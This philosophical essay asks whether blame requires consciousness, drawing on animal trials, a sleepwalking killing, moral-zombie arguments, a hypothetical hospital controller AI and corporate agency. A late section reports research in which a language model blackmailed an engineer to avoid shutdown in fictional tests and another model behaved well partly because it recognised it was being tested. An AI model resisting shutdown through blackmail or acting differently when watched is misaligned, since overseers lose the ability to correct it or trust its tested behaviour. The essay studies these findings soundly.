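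In 1587 the winegrowers of Saint-Julien, in Savoy, complained to a church court about weevils that were eating their vines. The insects' lawyers argued that God had created animals before humans and had given the animals plants to eat, and that it was unreasonable to apply human law to creatures that follow instinct. The winegrowers offered the weevils their own piece of land. Rats or insects seem to have destroyed the last page of the record, so nobody knows what the court finally decided.

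Some people in those centuries may have thought pigs were wicked, but the trials had other uses. Esther Cohen, a historian of medieval law, distinguishes the secular trials of single animals that had killed somebody from the church's proceedings against swarms of pests, but sees both as ways of asserting that human justice extended over the rest of nature. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggests that a trial made a frightening event easier to bear by turning a senseless accident into a crime. Peter Leeson, an economist, thinks that church courts tried vermin to strengthen belief in the church's power to punish, so that people would pay their tithes. People could have held trials for any of these reasons without believing that the animal was morally responsible, and the same is true of the trials of lifeless things that Plato proposed.

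The French jurist Philippe de Beaumanoir objected at the time, writing in the thirteenth century that lords should not try animals for killing people, because animals do not understand good and evil and the justice is wasted on them. Rowlands agrees, and said in IAI's *Animal Morality* that he assumes such trials are "just silly".

### The missing case

Wolves have experiences but are not blamed, so having experiences is not enough to make something blameworthy. This does not show that a machine without experiences could not be blameworthy, though people sometimes treat it as evidence for that. The table below separates experience from moral competence, meaning responsiveness to moral reasons.

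| | Morally competent | Not morally competent |
|---|---|---|
| **Has experience** | An ordinary adult: can be to blame | A wolf or a two-year-old: not to blame |
| **Has no experience** | A moral zombie: disputed | A rope, or version B of the controller: not to blame |

The mosquito belongs somewhere in the right-hand column. Scientists disagree about which row it belongs in, but the verdict is the same in both.

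Two rules fit all the undisputed cases. The first is that a being can be to blame if and only if it is morally competent. The second is that it must also have experience. Both rules give the same answer for the adult, the wolf and the rope. They differ only on the moral zombie, which behaves just like the adult but experiences nothing. More examples of innocent animals don't help us choose between the rules, because both already imply that the animals are innocent. To find out whether blame requires experience, we have to consider a being that is morally competent but has no experience, as the zombie is.

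That case is missing because nobody agrees on an example. Version D of the controller would be one if its explanations of why it was wrong to cut the power amount to understanding, and some philosophers would suggest corporations. Carissa Véliz would not accept version D, since she argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms are not moral agents. A defender of premise (4) thinks there can be no example, because nothing could have the competence without the experience. Someone else might accept that a zombie could be competent but still deny that it could be to blame, though they would need a reason other than the example of the wolf.

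## People who do harm without being aware of it

No known human is a moral zombie, but people sometimes do complicated things without being aware of them. Philosophers who think blame requires consciousness often begin with the case of Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old Canadian. In the early hours of 24 May 1987, he drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home, where they were asleep. He killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. Then he drove to a police station and said he had killed two people.

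According to the Supreme Court of Canada in *R. v. Parks* (1992), Parks had lost his job for stealing about $30,000 from his employer, but he got on particularly well with his mother-in-law, who called him the "gentle giant". He said he had been sleepwalking throughout. Five expert witnesses supported him, and the prosecution did not contradict them. A jury acquitted him of murder, the judge acquitted him of attempted murder, and the Supreme Court upheld the result.

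The court reasoned that the criminal law should punish only people who act voluntarily. This reasoning is about control, but Parks had controlled a car well enough to drive to the house. Anyone who uses his case to argue that blame requires consciousness has to explain why he was not in control of the killing.

### Levy's argument from control

Neil Levy argues in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) that people are to blame for an act only if they are conscious of the facts that give it its moral character, or of what they take those facts to be. *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (Caruso 2015) explains that people are conscious of information in Levy's sense when they can easily bring it to mind and it is guiding what they do. This is close to access consciousness, and Levy says he does not mean phenomenal consciousness.

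His argument relies on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain broadcasts conscious information to many of its systems at once, such as those for planning, memory and speech, while unconscious information reaches far fewer of them. Levy thinks people can check an act against the full range of their beliefs, values and goals only if the brain broadcasts the relevant facts. Without that check, they cannot respond flexibly to reasons, and the act does not express what they care about. Most theories of responsibility require one or the other.

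Levy explains Parks's driving by what he calls action scripts, chains of well-practised movements in which each movement triggers the next, as when an experienced driver changes gear. He also describes a woman who took a sleeping pill, got up in her sleep and sent three emails in six minutes, inviting friends to dinner and drinks. A script can respond to cues the person has practised with, such as a bend in the road, but not to anything else, however important. On Levy's account, Parks was not conscious that he was stabbing an innocent person or that she was begging him to stop.

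Levy thinks people can be responsible for their behaviour without knowing what causes it. In one experiment, trainee ministers crossing a campus to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and moaning. Of those who had plenty of time, 63% stopped to help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. Those who hurried past may not have realised how much the time pressure affected them. But they knew they were leaving a man who seemed to need help, so Levy thinks they can still be responsible.

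Hatcher (2022), in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, reports two scientific objections. Chandra Sripada argues that people have enough separate motivational systems to control their actions without first integrating the information. Mudrik and colleagues (2011) argued that unconscious processes can also integrate information, though later experiments have cast doubt on their result. Sripada's objection is more serious because it would stand even if only consciousness could integrate information. If he is right, someone could have enough control to be blameworthy without being conscious of what made the act wrong. Even then, Parks may have lacked that control, since nothing suggests that his mother-in-law's pleas could have stopped him.

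### The thief and the widow

Hatcher defends a different requirement, which does not depend on brain science. He develops it from one of Levy's examples, in which a thief, whom Hatcher calls Zac, takes a bag that he believes belongs to a poor widow. The widow is actually very rich and had thrown the bag away. Hatcher agrees with Levy that Zac could well be to blame.

Zac is to blame for taking the bag because he *thinks* its owner is poor, even if he does not believe that taking it is wrong. In fact somebody has thrown the bag away, and there is nothing wrong with taking a discarded bag. Blame therefore requires neither a belief that one is doing wrong nor awareness of a real reason against the act.

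Hatcher then changes the example so that the thought of the widow's poverty makes Zac hesitate, but he takes the bag anyway because of an unconscious desire to impress his dead father, who admired boldness. Zac still seems blameworthy. Hatcher says that Levy's view cannot explain this, because the widow's poverty does not motivate the theft. Levy might reply that the thought is already influencing Zac's behaviour by making him hesitate.

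On Hatcher's own view, people can be to blame only for how they respond to a reason they are conscious of. They can act because of the reason or in spite of it. Zac, for example, takes the bag in spite of the widow's poverty. If taking the bag also happened to signal a sniper to shoot the mayor, Hatcher says, Zac would not be to blame for giving the signal, because he was not conscious of any reason that bore on it. For Hatcher, someone is conscious of a reason when it is available to motivate them in deliberate reasoning. He takes no position on how this relates to phenomenal consciousness.

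Hatcher starts from the idea that blame requires responding to a reason. Chimpanzees do that when they detect a rival's motives and attack, but he assumes that only persons can be to blame. So blame must require a way of responding to reasons that only persons have. He says that the capacity for reasoning is what makes something a person, so the reason must be available to that capacity.

An opponent could say that people differ from animals in having moral concepts, which they can also use unconsciously, as a quarterback uses his knowledge of the game in a last-minute pass. Hatcher replies that these concepts would have to be too hard for any animal but easy enough for nearly every human, and that it is ad hoc to assume they are. This is a good reply to philosophers who think that responding to a moral reason requires the concepts of the correct moral theory. It is less convincing about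 the ordinary concept of wrong, which most children acquire and no chimpanzee is known to have.

### Forgetting and unnoticed motives

George Sher's best-known example is a problem for both views. On a hot day, Alessandra drives to school with the family dog to collect her children. One of them is in trouble, and she spends several hours sorting it out and forgets the dog locked in the car. Sher thinks she is to blame, even though she never thinks of the dog while she is inside.

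Hatcher replies that when Alessandra shut the car door, she was conscious that the dog was inside and that the day was hot. These were reasons to make sure she would remember the dog, but she failed to do so. This reply works for the case as he describes it, but many people would still blame her if the school had phoned as she was parking and she had got out in the middle of the call without a thought for the dog.

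When someone does harm without being aware of it, people often trace the blame to something she did earlier, when she was aware of the risk. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, doubt that this always works. Taking a dog along on errands on a hot day is not nearly as bad as leaving it in a hot car, so blame for taking the dog along does not fully explain blame for leaving it in the car. Shepherd and Levy (2020), in *Consciousness and Morality*, think that people who forget have a strong excuse, and that our intuitions otherwise rest on a mistaken picture of what consciousness does.

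Nomy Arpaly points out that people can act from morally bad motives without noticing them, and thinks they can still be to blame. Levy reaches the opposite conclusion about one example, an experiment in which participants compared a man and a woman who had applied to be chief of police. One applicant was streetwise and the other was well educated, and participants rated whichever quality the man had as more important for the job. Levy accepts that these decisions were sexist, but concludes that the participants were not directly responsible for the sexism, because they were conscious only of the reason they had made up and so could not check the sexism against their own values. King and Carruthers point out that what people do without reflecting sometimes seems to reveal more about them, which can make their behaviour look worse.

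Someone who acts on a bad motive without noticing it is not necessarily a counterexample to Hatcher's view. Zac, for example, does not know why he is stealing the bag, but he is conscious of a reason not to. Arpaly's cases count against Hatcher only if the person is not conscious of any reason against the act.

Arpaly also uses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he ought to turn Jim in. She thinks Huck deserves praise because Jim's humanity moves him, even though he is not conscious of it as a reason. Hatcher replies that Huck lacks the words for what moves him but is conscious of it, since he knows he would feel bad about giving Jim up.

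### A punch from the blind side

Philosophers' intuitions conflict here, so it helps to know what other people think. Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, gave each of 166 adults one of four versions of a story about a man named Jim. Because of a neurological defect, Jim cannot consciously see anything on his right, though his brain still processes it. He loses $100 to Larry at darts. Larry creeps up beside him and sneers, and Jim punches him in the nose. The versions differ in whether Larry is on Jim's blind or sighted side, and in whether Jim is a violent man who is proud of it or a committed pacifist.

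Participants rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that Jim had acted of his own free will. Shepherd reports that their answers about moral responsibility followed much the same pattern.

| | Jim consciously sees Larry | Jim does not consciously see Larry |
|---|---|---|
| **Violent Jim** | 5.64 | 4.17 |
| **Peaceful Jim** | 5.06 | 4.21 |

Awareness made a large difference, while Jim's character had no statistically significant effect. Most participants still thought Jim had acted freely to some degree when he could not see Larry, partly because 40 of the 99 people who read a blind-side version said Jim was aware of punching Larry. The other 59 gave an average rating of 3.85, still slightly above the midpoint of 3.5. The experiment suggests that people treat a lack of awareness as a partial excuse.

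In a second experiment, Jim hit Larry with a hand he could not consciously control. The average ratings for free will fell to 2.91 for violent Jim and 2.14 for peaceful Jim. Participants still tended to hold violent Jim morally responsible, with an average rating of 4.03. Shepherd suspects they did so because they wanted to blame him.

In the third experiment, Shepherd asked 179 adults to imagine Sal, a humanoid machine that behaves just like a human being and either steals a stranger's wallet or returns it. Some read that machines like Sal feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate. Others read that they do none of these things. The average rating for free will was 4.98 for the conscious machine and 2.97 for the one without consciousness, and the ratings for responsibility and blame were similar.

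This is better evidence about machines than the punch, but the description changed two things at once. People who read that Sal does not "consciously deliberate" may have concluded that Sal does not deliberate at all. If so, they were not judging a machine that reasons without feeling anything.

### Three claims about awareness

People who discuss these cases often run together three claims:

1. Nobody is to blame for an act unless they were aware, at the time, of something that counted against it.
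2. Nothing can be to blame for anything unless it has access consciousness.
3. Nothing can be to blame for anything unless it has phenomenal consciousness.

Parks's acquittal supports the first claim. Alessandra and the biased participants count against it, if they are to blame and we cannot trace that blame to an earlier moment of awareness. Jim's punch supports only a weaker version, that awareness increases blame.

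None of these cases refutes the second claim, because everyone in them normally has access consciousness. Alessandra forgets the dog, but she could have thought about it and acted on the thought. Sher says that people who had no conscious thoughts and never consciously deliberated would not be responsible. Semler thinks access consciousness is plainly necessary for moral agency. Levy's argument supports the second claim as well as the first, because a being that could never make information widely available would always be in the sleepwalker's position.

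Only the experiment with Sal tests the third claim, the consciousness requirement, and it is evidence only of what people believe. Parks's case doesn't support the requirement, even though he was asleep. If he had been having a vivid dream about swimming, he would have had experiences but still been unaware that he was stabbing anyone, and the acquittal would have been just as fair. King and Carruthers similarly argue that people are excused because they don't know the circumstances or consequences of what they do, and that how the act feels has little to do with it.

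### The sleepwalker and the machine

Levy's argument about people also has implications for machines. While Parks slept, information about what he was doing did not reach the rest of his beliefs and values. In a machine without experience, such information could in principle reach the rest of the machine's beliefs and values. Levy says philosophical zombies raise no problem for his view, because they "lack nothing in the way of awareness". If his argument is sound, it could therefore be a reason to excuse a sleeping man but not a machine that feels nothing.

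Version C of the hospital controller is more like the sleepwalker, because nothing it learned about the patients could change its decision. Version D is a better candidate, because it has access consciousness of what is wrong with cutting the power. To meet Levy's condition, it would also need that information to reach its other goals and plans, and something like values of its own to weigh the information against.

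Hatcher's view suggests also testing whether the information could have led version D to leave the power on without anyone first altering the system. If the software would always choose the cheapest option, whatever explanation it produced, the explanation would not affect its choice, and version D would not have cut the power *in spite of* a reason. Passing these tests would not show that the machine was to blame, since both philosophers describe only a necessary condition for blame. Levy has also argued, on separate grounds to do with luck, that nobody is ever truly to blame for anything.

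A defender of the consciousness requirement could answer that no machine could pass the tests without having experiences. Shepherd and Levy point out that most theories of consciousness, including the global workspace theory, are meant to explain experience as well as access. If broadcasting information widely is all that experience is, then any machine that met Levy's condition would be conscious. But this would not excuse machines in general, because engineers who built the broadcasting system would have built the experience too. If experience is something more than broadcasting, Levy's argument gives no reason to think that blame requires it.

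## Whether something that feels nothing can understand wrongdoing

Levy asks whether information about an act reaches the rest of an agent's mind. Carissa Véliz thinks a machine could have all the information and still not understand what is wrong with hurting someone. In *Moral zombies* she accepts that we can imagine a moral zombie, which would give to charity, betray people and cry at sad films without feeling anything. But she argues that it is incoherent as a moral agent. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

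1. A moral agent must be able to respond to moral reasons.
2. To respond to moral reasons, a being must care about them and must grasp what suffering is.
3. Only a sentient being can care about anything or grasp what suffering is.
4. A moral zombie is not sentient.

Véliz thinks that neither moral zombies nor algorithms are moral agents. Because she requires moral agents to be sentient, a being that saw colours but never found anything pleasant or unpleasant would not be one either.

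Suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot, and she asks it to move because it hurts. The zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, since it has never felt pain. When people think of injuring somebody, they remember what an injury feels like, and they flinch. Véliz compares this to a moral laboratory inside each of us. The "values" of a machine that feels nothing would be at most items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

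The argument rests on two claims, that the zombie does not know what pain is and that nothing matters to it. These claims need separate treatment because a torturer may know exactly what pain is like and not care about his victim's pain.

### Concepts of pain and wrongness

Semler's answer to the claim about knowledge is that having a concept means, roughly, being able to use it accurately, including in new combinations. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. For moral concepts, she also requires the ability to tell moral rules from conventions. Nobody needs a particular feeling to have the concept of equality, and a person who has never touched sandpaper can know that it is rough.

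Pain is a harder case, because how it feels is a large part of what it is. But Semler points out that we also have a third-person concept of pain, which a doctor uses when she judges that a patient is in pain without feeling any herself. A machine could know which injuries cause pain, how people in pain behave, that they want it to stop, and that causing it is bad. It would lack only the knowledge of how pain feels, and Semler thinks it would still know enough to work out its obligations.

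Raffaele Rodogno disagrees, and compares wrongness to colour. He imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of everything she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but she cannot grasp why some colours are calming, because that depends on how they look. Rodogno thinks moral emotions play the same part in the concept of wrongness as visual experience does in the concept of colour.

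Semler replies that someone can miss a few inferences and still have the concept, and that the woman could learn that blue calms people and even how it affects their brains. The first reply is stronger, because her concept of red, even if incomplete, is good enough for her to be blamed for a crash. If her device indicated that a traffic light was red and she told the driver to go, the crash would be her fault.

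### Recognising a reason and acting on it

For Semler, responding to moral reasons has three parts. In her example, Aleks can take a quick path home, on which he will injure a bystander, or a slower one, on which he will injure nobody. He has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it as a reason against the quick path, and let it affect his choice, so that he would choose differently if the facts were different. A person can have one of these abilities and lack another. Someone who has trouble reading faces may fully accept that pain is a reason to stop and still fail to notice that anybody is in pain.

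Feelings help people with all three, as Semler says, by drawing attention to other people's trouble and making it easier to act in time. But people also learn about suffering from written reports, and they sometimes have to act against their feelings to do the right thing. Véliz holds that an agent can change course in response to a reason only if it can *feel* its pull. Semler asks us to imagine discovering that someone had made many sensible moral decisions, each taking account of the facts, without being influenced by any feeling. We would hardly conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

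Véliz also argues that nobody can reduce morality to a set of instructions. An engineer who wants a robot not to make people suffer might program it never to make them cry. It would then refuse to vaccinate children. The engineer could add an exception for vaccination, but the robot would eventually meet a case that nobody had thought of. This is a serious problem for machines that follow lists of rules, but a conscious official who followed such a list would have the same problem, so it does not show that the machine fails because it cannot feel.

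### Hills on understanding why

Even a perfect rulebook would not give its user understanding. Semler suggests a moral version of Searle's Chinese room, in which a man looks up the right response to each situation without knowing why it is right. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills similarly distinguishes knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. Hills thinks that a woman who relies only on a reliable friend's word that eating meat is wrong may know that it is wrong, but does not understand why.

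Hills lists six abilities that go with understanding why something is so. Applied to the hospital controller, they are the abilities to:

1. follow somebody else's explanation of why cutting the power is wrong;
2. explain it in its own words;
3. conclude from the facts about the patients that cutting the power would be wrong;
4. draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the facts are slightly different;
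5. give the right explanation when told that cutting the power is wrong;
6. give the right explanation in the similar case.

Semler argues that none of these abilities requires experience, because they all consist of reasoning and applying concepts to new situations. That is hard to deny of any one of them, so an opponent has to say that the list leaves something out. Paulina Sliwa objects that people sometimes know that an act is wrong without being able to explain why, and she thinks feelings give us a fuller grasp of what makes it wrong. But she accepts that people can reach moral understanding in several ways, so her view allows for a being that reaches it without feelings.

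### Whether some feeling is necessary

Véliz claims that a moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. She does not think it must have felt every kind of pain, because it can work out the rest from that sense. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour.

Semler thinks that extrapolating from one's own experience contributes less to understanding than it seems to. Someone who has been sad does not understand depression as a result, and a depressed friend could reasonably resent the suggestion that they do. Nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus, yet people understand why it may be wrong to hurt one. And if a man could never understand what women face at work because he had not experienced it, he would have too easy an excuse for failing to understand.

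Some people have never felt physical pain because of a rare genetic condition. In a 2006 study, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues asked twelve of them to estimate how much various injuries would hurt. Their estimates were generally similar to other people's when they read about the injuries, but lower and more varied when they watched videos of injuries that did not show the victim's reaction. So people can learn a good deal about pain without feeling it, though they may miss it when they can't see or hear the victim react.

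But these people have felt fear and grief, as have Mel and everybody else in Semler's examples. Semler admits that no known being has moral understanding without experience, and she calls her claim that one could exist somewhat speculative. She thinks she has at least shifted the burden of proof to her opponents, who must explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough for understanding wrongness, and why having felt something bad would help with morality more widely.

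Hills's distinction gives them a possible answer to the first demand. If a zombie knows that pain is bad, it may know this only by taking somebody's word for it, as the woman in Hills's example knows that eating meat is wrong. The zombie can add that people try hard to avoid pain, but people also try hard to avoid unlucky numbers. Somebody who has been in pain can see why avoiding it is different, and the zombie's explanation leaves that reason out.

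This seems to be the best case for requiring experience, and it has some force when the wrong consists in making someone suffer. It has less force in the hospital case, because doctors often sedate patients on ventilators, so the six may have felt nothing when they died. Cutting the power was wrong mainly because it killed six people without their consent for $42. An opponent can answer that death is bad because of the experiences it takes away, which reintroduces the missing step. Even then, the machine could know that it was taking away everything the patients valued.

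People can also be to blame for harm they understand only secondhand. Suppose a visitor to a foreign country learns that a gesture that means nothing to him deeply humiliates people there, and he makes it at a waiter anyway. Unlike a being without consciousness, he has felt humiliation in other situations. But he is still to blame even though he takes it entirely on trust that this gesture humiliates anyone.

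The second demand is harder to meet, because it is not obvious how having had a toothache would help anyone see what is wrong with rigging an election.

### Whether anything matters to a zombie

The claim about caring may hold even if the zombie knows all it needs to. Véliz follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A system that believes six patients will die if it cuts the power needs something more to make it leave the power on, which she thinks must be a feeling. She quotes David Shoemaker, who says that without emotional investment "all options are on an equal footing".

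Taken literally, that claim is false of version C of the controller, which scores one option at 42 and the other at 0. Véliz would say that version C ranks its options without valuing either. The distinction is a good one, but much of the difference between valuing and ranking lies in what an agent does. Someone who values honesty notices when it is at risk, defends it against bad arguments, and gives up other things for it. A machine without experience could in principle do all of this. If Véliz replies that none of this counts as caring unless the agent feels something, she makes her third premise true by definition. She then needs a separate argument that responding to moral reasons requires caring that is felt.

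Semler agrees that a moral agent needs motivation, but not that it has to come from feelings. If a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, then a machine that feels nothing could want strangers to be well off. It might have fewer selfish desires than people, since satisfying them would give it no pleasure. She points out that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure, and that Kantians think duty can move us regardless of how we feel.

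Hume is not much help to Véliz here. He thought some desires are calm, and that people know them more by their effects than by how they feel. But he wrote that these desires cause "little" emotion, not that they cause none.

### What psychopaths know

Both sides appeal to psychopaths, who typically show little remorse or sympathy and often act on impulse. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone else feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. On the usual account, psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy. That makes them the closest real example of a being that understands other people without feeling for them, though unlike the machine in question, they are conscious.

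Véliz treats psychopaths as evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. She says that they can report what other people consider wrong but have no moral conviction of their own, and she agrees with Levy that they are not full moral agents. Elisa Aaltola compares them with autistic people, who on the account she accepts have high affective empathy and low cognitive empathy. She concludes that moral agency depends on affective empathy. If she is right, a machine that feels nothing could never be a moral agent, because affective empathy involves sharing another's feelings.

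Semler offers other explanations. Psychopaths may understand that their acts are wrong and do them anyway, which would still make them moral agents, though bad ones. Or they may fall short of moral agency because they control their own behaviour poorly, which is a separate problem from lacking empathy.

Experiments have not settled what psychopaths know about right and wrong. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals whether various acts would still be wrong if there were no rule against them. Most people answer that hitting someone would still be wrong but talking in class would not. The psychopaths tended to treat both as wrong regardless of the rules. Blair suggested they might have been trying to show that they had reformed.

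Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove that incentive in a 2012 study of prison inmates. They told the inmates that other people had judged half the acts on a list to be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked the inmates to pick out those acts. The inmates' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Semler could take this as evidence that psychopaths know right from wrong, but inmates could do well on the test by knowing what others think, and Véliz never denied that psychopaths know that.

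Both readings weaken part of Véliz's argument. If psychopaths understand that their acts are wrong, moral understanding does not require much feeling for others. If they don't, they must lack something other than a sense of pain, because they know what pain is like. Véliz replies that the more callous psychopaths tend to tolerate more pain and may be less sentient than other people. But someone who can bear a great deal of pain still knows what it feels like. These objections weaken her claim about knowledge more than her claim about caring. Still, we can learn little about machines from psychopaths' indifference to other people's feelings, because a machine might be built to give those feelings a great deal of weight.

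### Whether anyone can reason with a machine

In 2021 Véliz wrote that people can program an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons. A killer robot, she said, could not become a pacifist by considering the consequences of killing. This fairly describes the systems she had in mind, such as those that pick out poor people as likely customers for worthless degrees, but it does not describe language models well. If a user tells a model that the files it is about to delete belong to somebody else, the model may well leave them alone, although nobody has changed its program.

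An argument that a person hears is also an input, so it would not be enough for Véliz to answer that the user's sentence is just another input. The relevant test is whether good arguments work better than bad ones. In *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), a thesis that Véliz and Hills supervised, Semler cites a 2023 experiment in which models often gave up correct answers when users raised invalid objections. She concluded that the models of the time were not moral agents, though she thinks a machine without experience could be one.

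Her main complaint was about the machines' motives. Developers had trained ChatGPT on human ratings, so she argued that when it declined to write something racist, it was predicting what people would rate highly. She compared it to a man who does not tell a sexist joke because the women in the room would stop talking to him, which isn't a moral reason.

Models have improved much since then, but fluent moral argument is still weak evidence of understanding. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem", in which a model may produce moral conclusions by a process quite unlike the reasoning it presents. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people rated models' moral advice at least as highly as professional ethicists'. It also cites findings that models adapt their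 justifications to who seems to be asking. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gave moral dilemmas to 13 models and sorted their justifications by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. All 13 mostly gave justifications from the two highest stages, which appeal to general principles, but some used them to support choices typical of a lower stage.

A better test is to change the situation and see what happens. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes did something seriously wrong in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations only reduced the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values and ethics reduced the rate to about 3%.

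They then trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This reduced the rate to about 1%, using one twenty-eighth of the data needed to reach that rate with examples resembling the tests. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit. After learning to advise other people, it behaved better itself in situations that looked quite different. That is some evidence for the fourth of Hills's abilities, which concerns similar cases, and for a link between the model's explanations and its conduct.

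The model's explanations changed too. Before the training, models that chose blackmail often gave explanations like version D's account of the power cut. One called the threat an ethical grey area, noted that it might count as blackmail, and went ahead because the stakes were high. After the training, the model wrote that using an engineer's affair against him would violate his privacy and manipulate him, and that people should shut down an AI willing to do this to avoid being shut down.

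Other findings make this look less like understanding. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A person who understood why sabotaging medical research is wrong would see that it was wrong whatever name they were given. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) discusses a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% for misconduct on Anthropic's existing tests. It had become good at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The model's perfect score therefore depended partly on recognising the tests, though it still behaved well most of the time without full use of that ability.

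In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported that training meant to improve models' conduct often generalises poorly and may change their behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. This makes it harder to tell whether a model's stated reasons produced its behaviour.

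Present models have some of the abilities Hills describes, often to a high standard, but they do not exercise them reliably. Whether they understand wrongdoing depends on how much reliability understanding requires, and people are not perfectly reliable either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* sets a higher standard, which includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others in moral competence, and concludes that current models do not meet it. But the faults researchers have found in models are that they are sensitive to irrelevant details, behave well for an audience, and do not carry their principles over into action. Conscious people have all of these faults, so the faults are not evidence that a lack of experience causes them.

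### The two controllers that knew about the deaths

Version C of the hospital controller represents the six deaths but has none of the abilities Hills describes. Giving each death more weight would make it leave the ventilators on, but it still could not explain why that was right or apply the lesson to anything its formula left out, such as a patient's refusal of treatment. Véliz's description of values as weighted items on a list would fit it whatever the weights, and Semler would agree that it does not understand what it did.

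Version D can explain why cutting the power is wrong. Suppose a nurse then asks it about a patient who wants his ventilator switched off, and about a shortage in which keeping one ward running means cutting off another. She also tries a bad argument, that the six patients would have died some day anyway. If version D answers all of this well, then on Hills's account it understands why the act was wrong. Véliz would deny that it understands, but version D's explanation of this particular wrong does not depend on knowing how pain feels.

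It also has to be able to act on what it understands. If only cost ever changes what version D does, it fails both Hatcher's test and the third part of Semler's account of responding to reasons. But version D may have paid higher prices on other nights because it recognised that letting patients die would be wrong, and put the $42 first on this night. In that case it could have spared the six patients for a moral reason but did not, which makes it a much stronger candidate for blame.

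## Corporations as agents without consciousness of their own

Version D of the hospital controller is imaginary, but some philosophers think real corporations can respond to moral reasons without having any experience of their own. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while a test was running. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. People blamed Volkswagen itself as well as individual engineers and managers.

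If Volkswagen was to blame in its own right and has no conscious experience, the consciousness requirement is false. Not everyone accepts that companies lack experience. Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian report in *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?* that the intuition that groups feel nothing is partly specific to some cultures. But most philosophers who think companies can be responsible do not claim that companies feel anything, so we assume here that only the people in a company have experiences.

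In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit give three conditions for holding a group responsible:

1. It faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and evidence it needs to judge the options.
3. It has the control it needs to choose between them.

None of these conditions mentions experience. List and Pettit argue that a company can meet the third even though people carry out everything it does. They compare the company to boiling water in a closed flask. One molecule cracks the glass, but the water's temperature made it nearly certain that some molecule would. Similarly, one employee may open the valve that empties waste into a river, but the company's policies may have made it nearly certain that somebody would.

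### A position that no director holds

A company's position can also differ from its directors' opinions. Suppose three directors have to decide whether to repair a chemical plant. They agree that the company should repair it if and only if the plant is dangerous and the repair is affordable.

| | Is the plant dangerous? | Is the repair affordable? | Should we repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
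| **Director B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's opinions are consistent, but the board has decided, by two votes to one each time, that the plant is dangerous, that the company can afford to repair it, and that the company should not repair it. If one person held all three opinions and the plant exploded, she would be an obvious person to blame, but no director holds all three.

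List and Pettit think a group has to resolve such conflicts to function as an agent. If the directors vote only on the first two questions and let the answers settle the third, the company will repair the plant, although two of them oppose the repair. If they vote only on the third, the company will leave the plant as it is, and the board will not have agreed on a reason. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent answers if it allows every consistent set of opinions, gives the directors equal weight and treats all questions alike.

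In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that a group moral agent's responsibility does not reduce to that of its members. The vote supports part of this view by showing that a company's position on a question can differ from the majority's opinion. But it does not show that the company understands its position. A spreadsheet could derive "repair" from the directors' first two answers without understanding anything about explosions.

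### Guilt that nobody feels

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, rely less on voting puzzles than on how offices normally work. Employees carry out policies they dislike, and directors are supposed to reason from the company's commitments, whatever they personally prefer. Junior staff decide which proposals reach the board, so directors who all care about the environment may approve a polluting plan because nobody showed them a cleaner one. Björnsson and Hess conclude that companies can have commitments of their own, which guide their actions much as beliefs and desires guide a person's.

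Many philosophers think that a full moral agent must also be capable of guilt and indignation. An indignant person demands that the wrongdoer recognise the wrong, and a wrongdoer who feels guilty does so. Björnsson and Hess argue that a company can have a "moral equivalent" of guilt, a state that plays the same role, though they do not claim that companies feel guilty. On their account, guilt involves believing that one is to blame, dwelling on the fault, accepting criticism, compensating victims and changing one's ways. At least part of this has to come directly from recognising the fault and not from a wish to look good.

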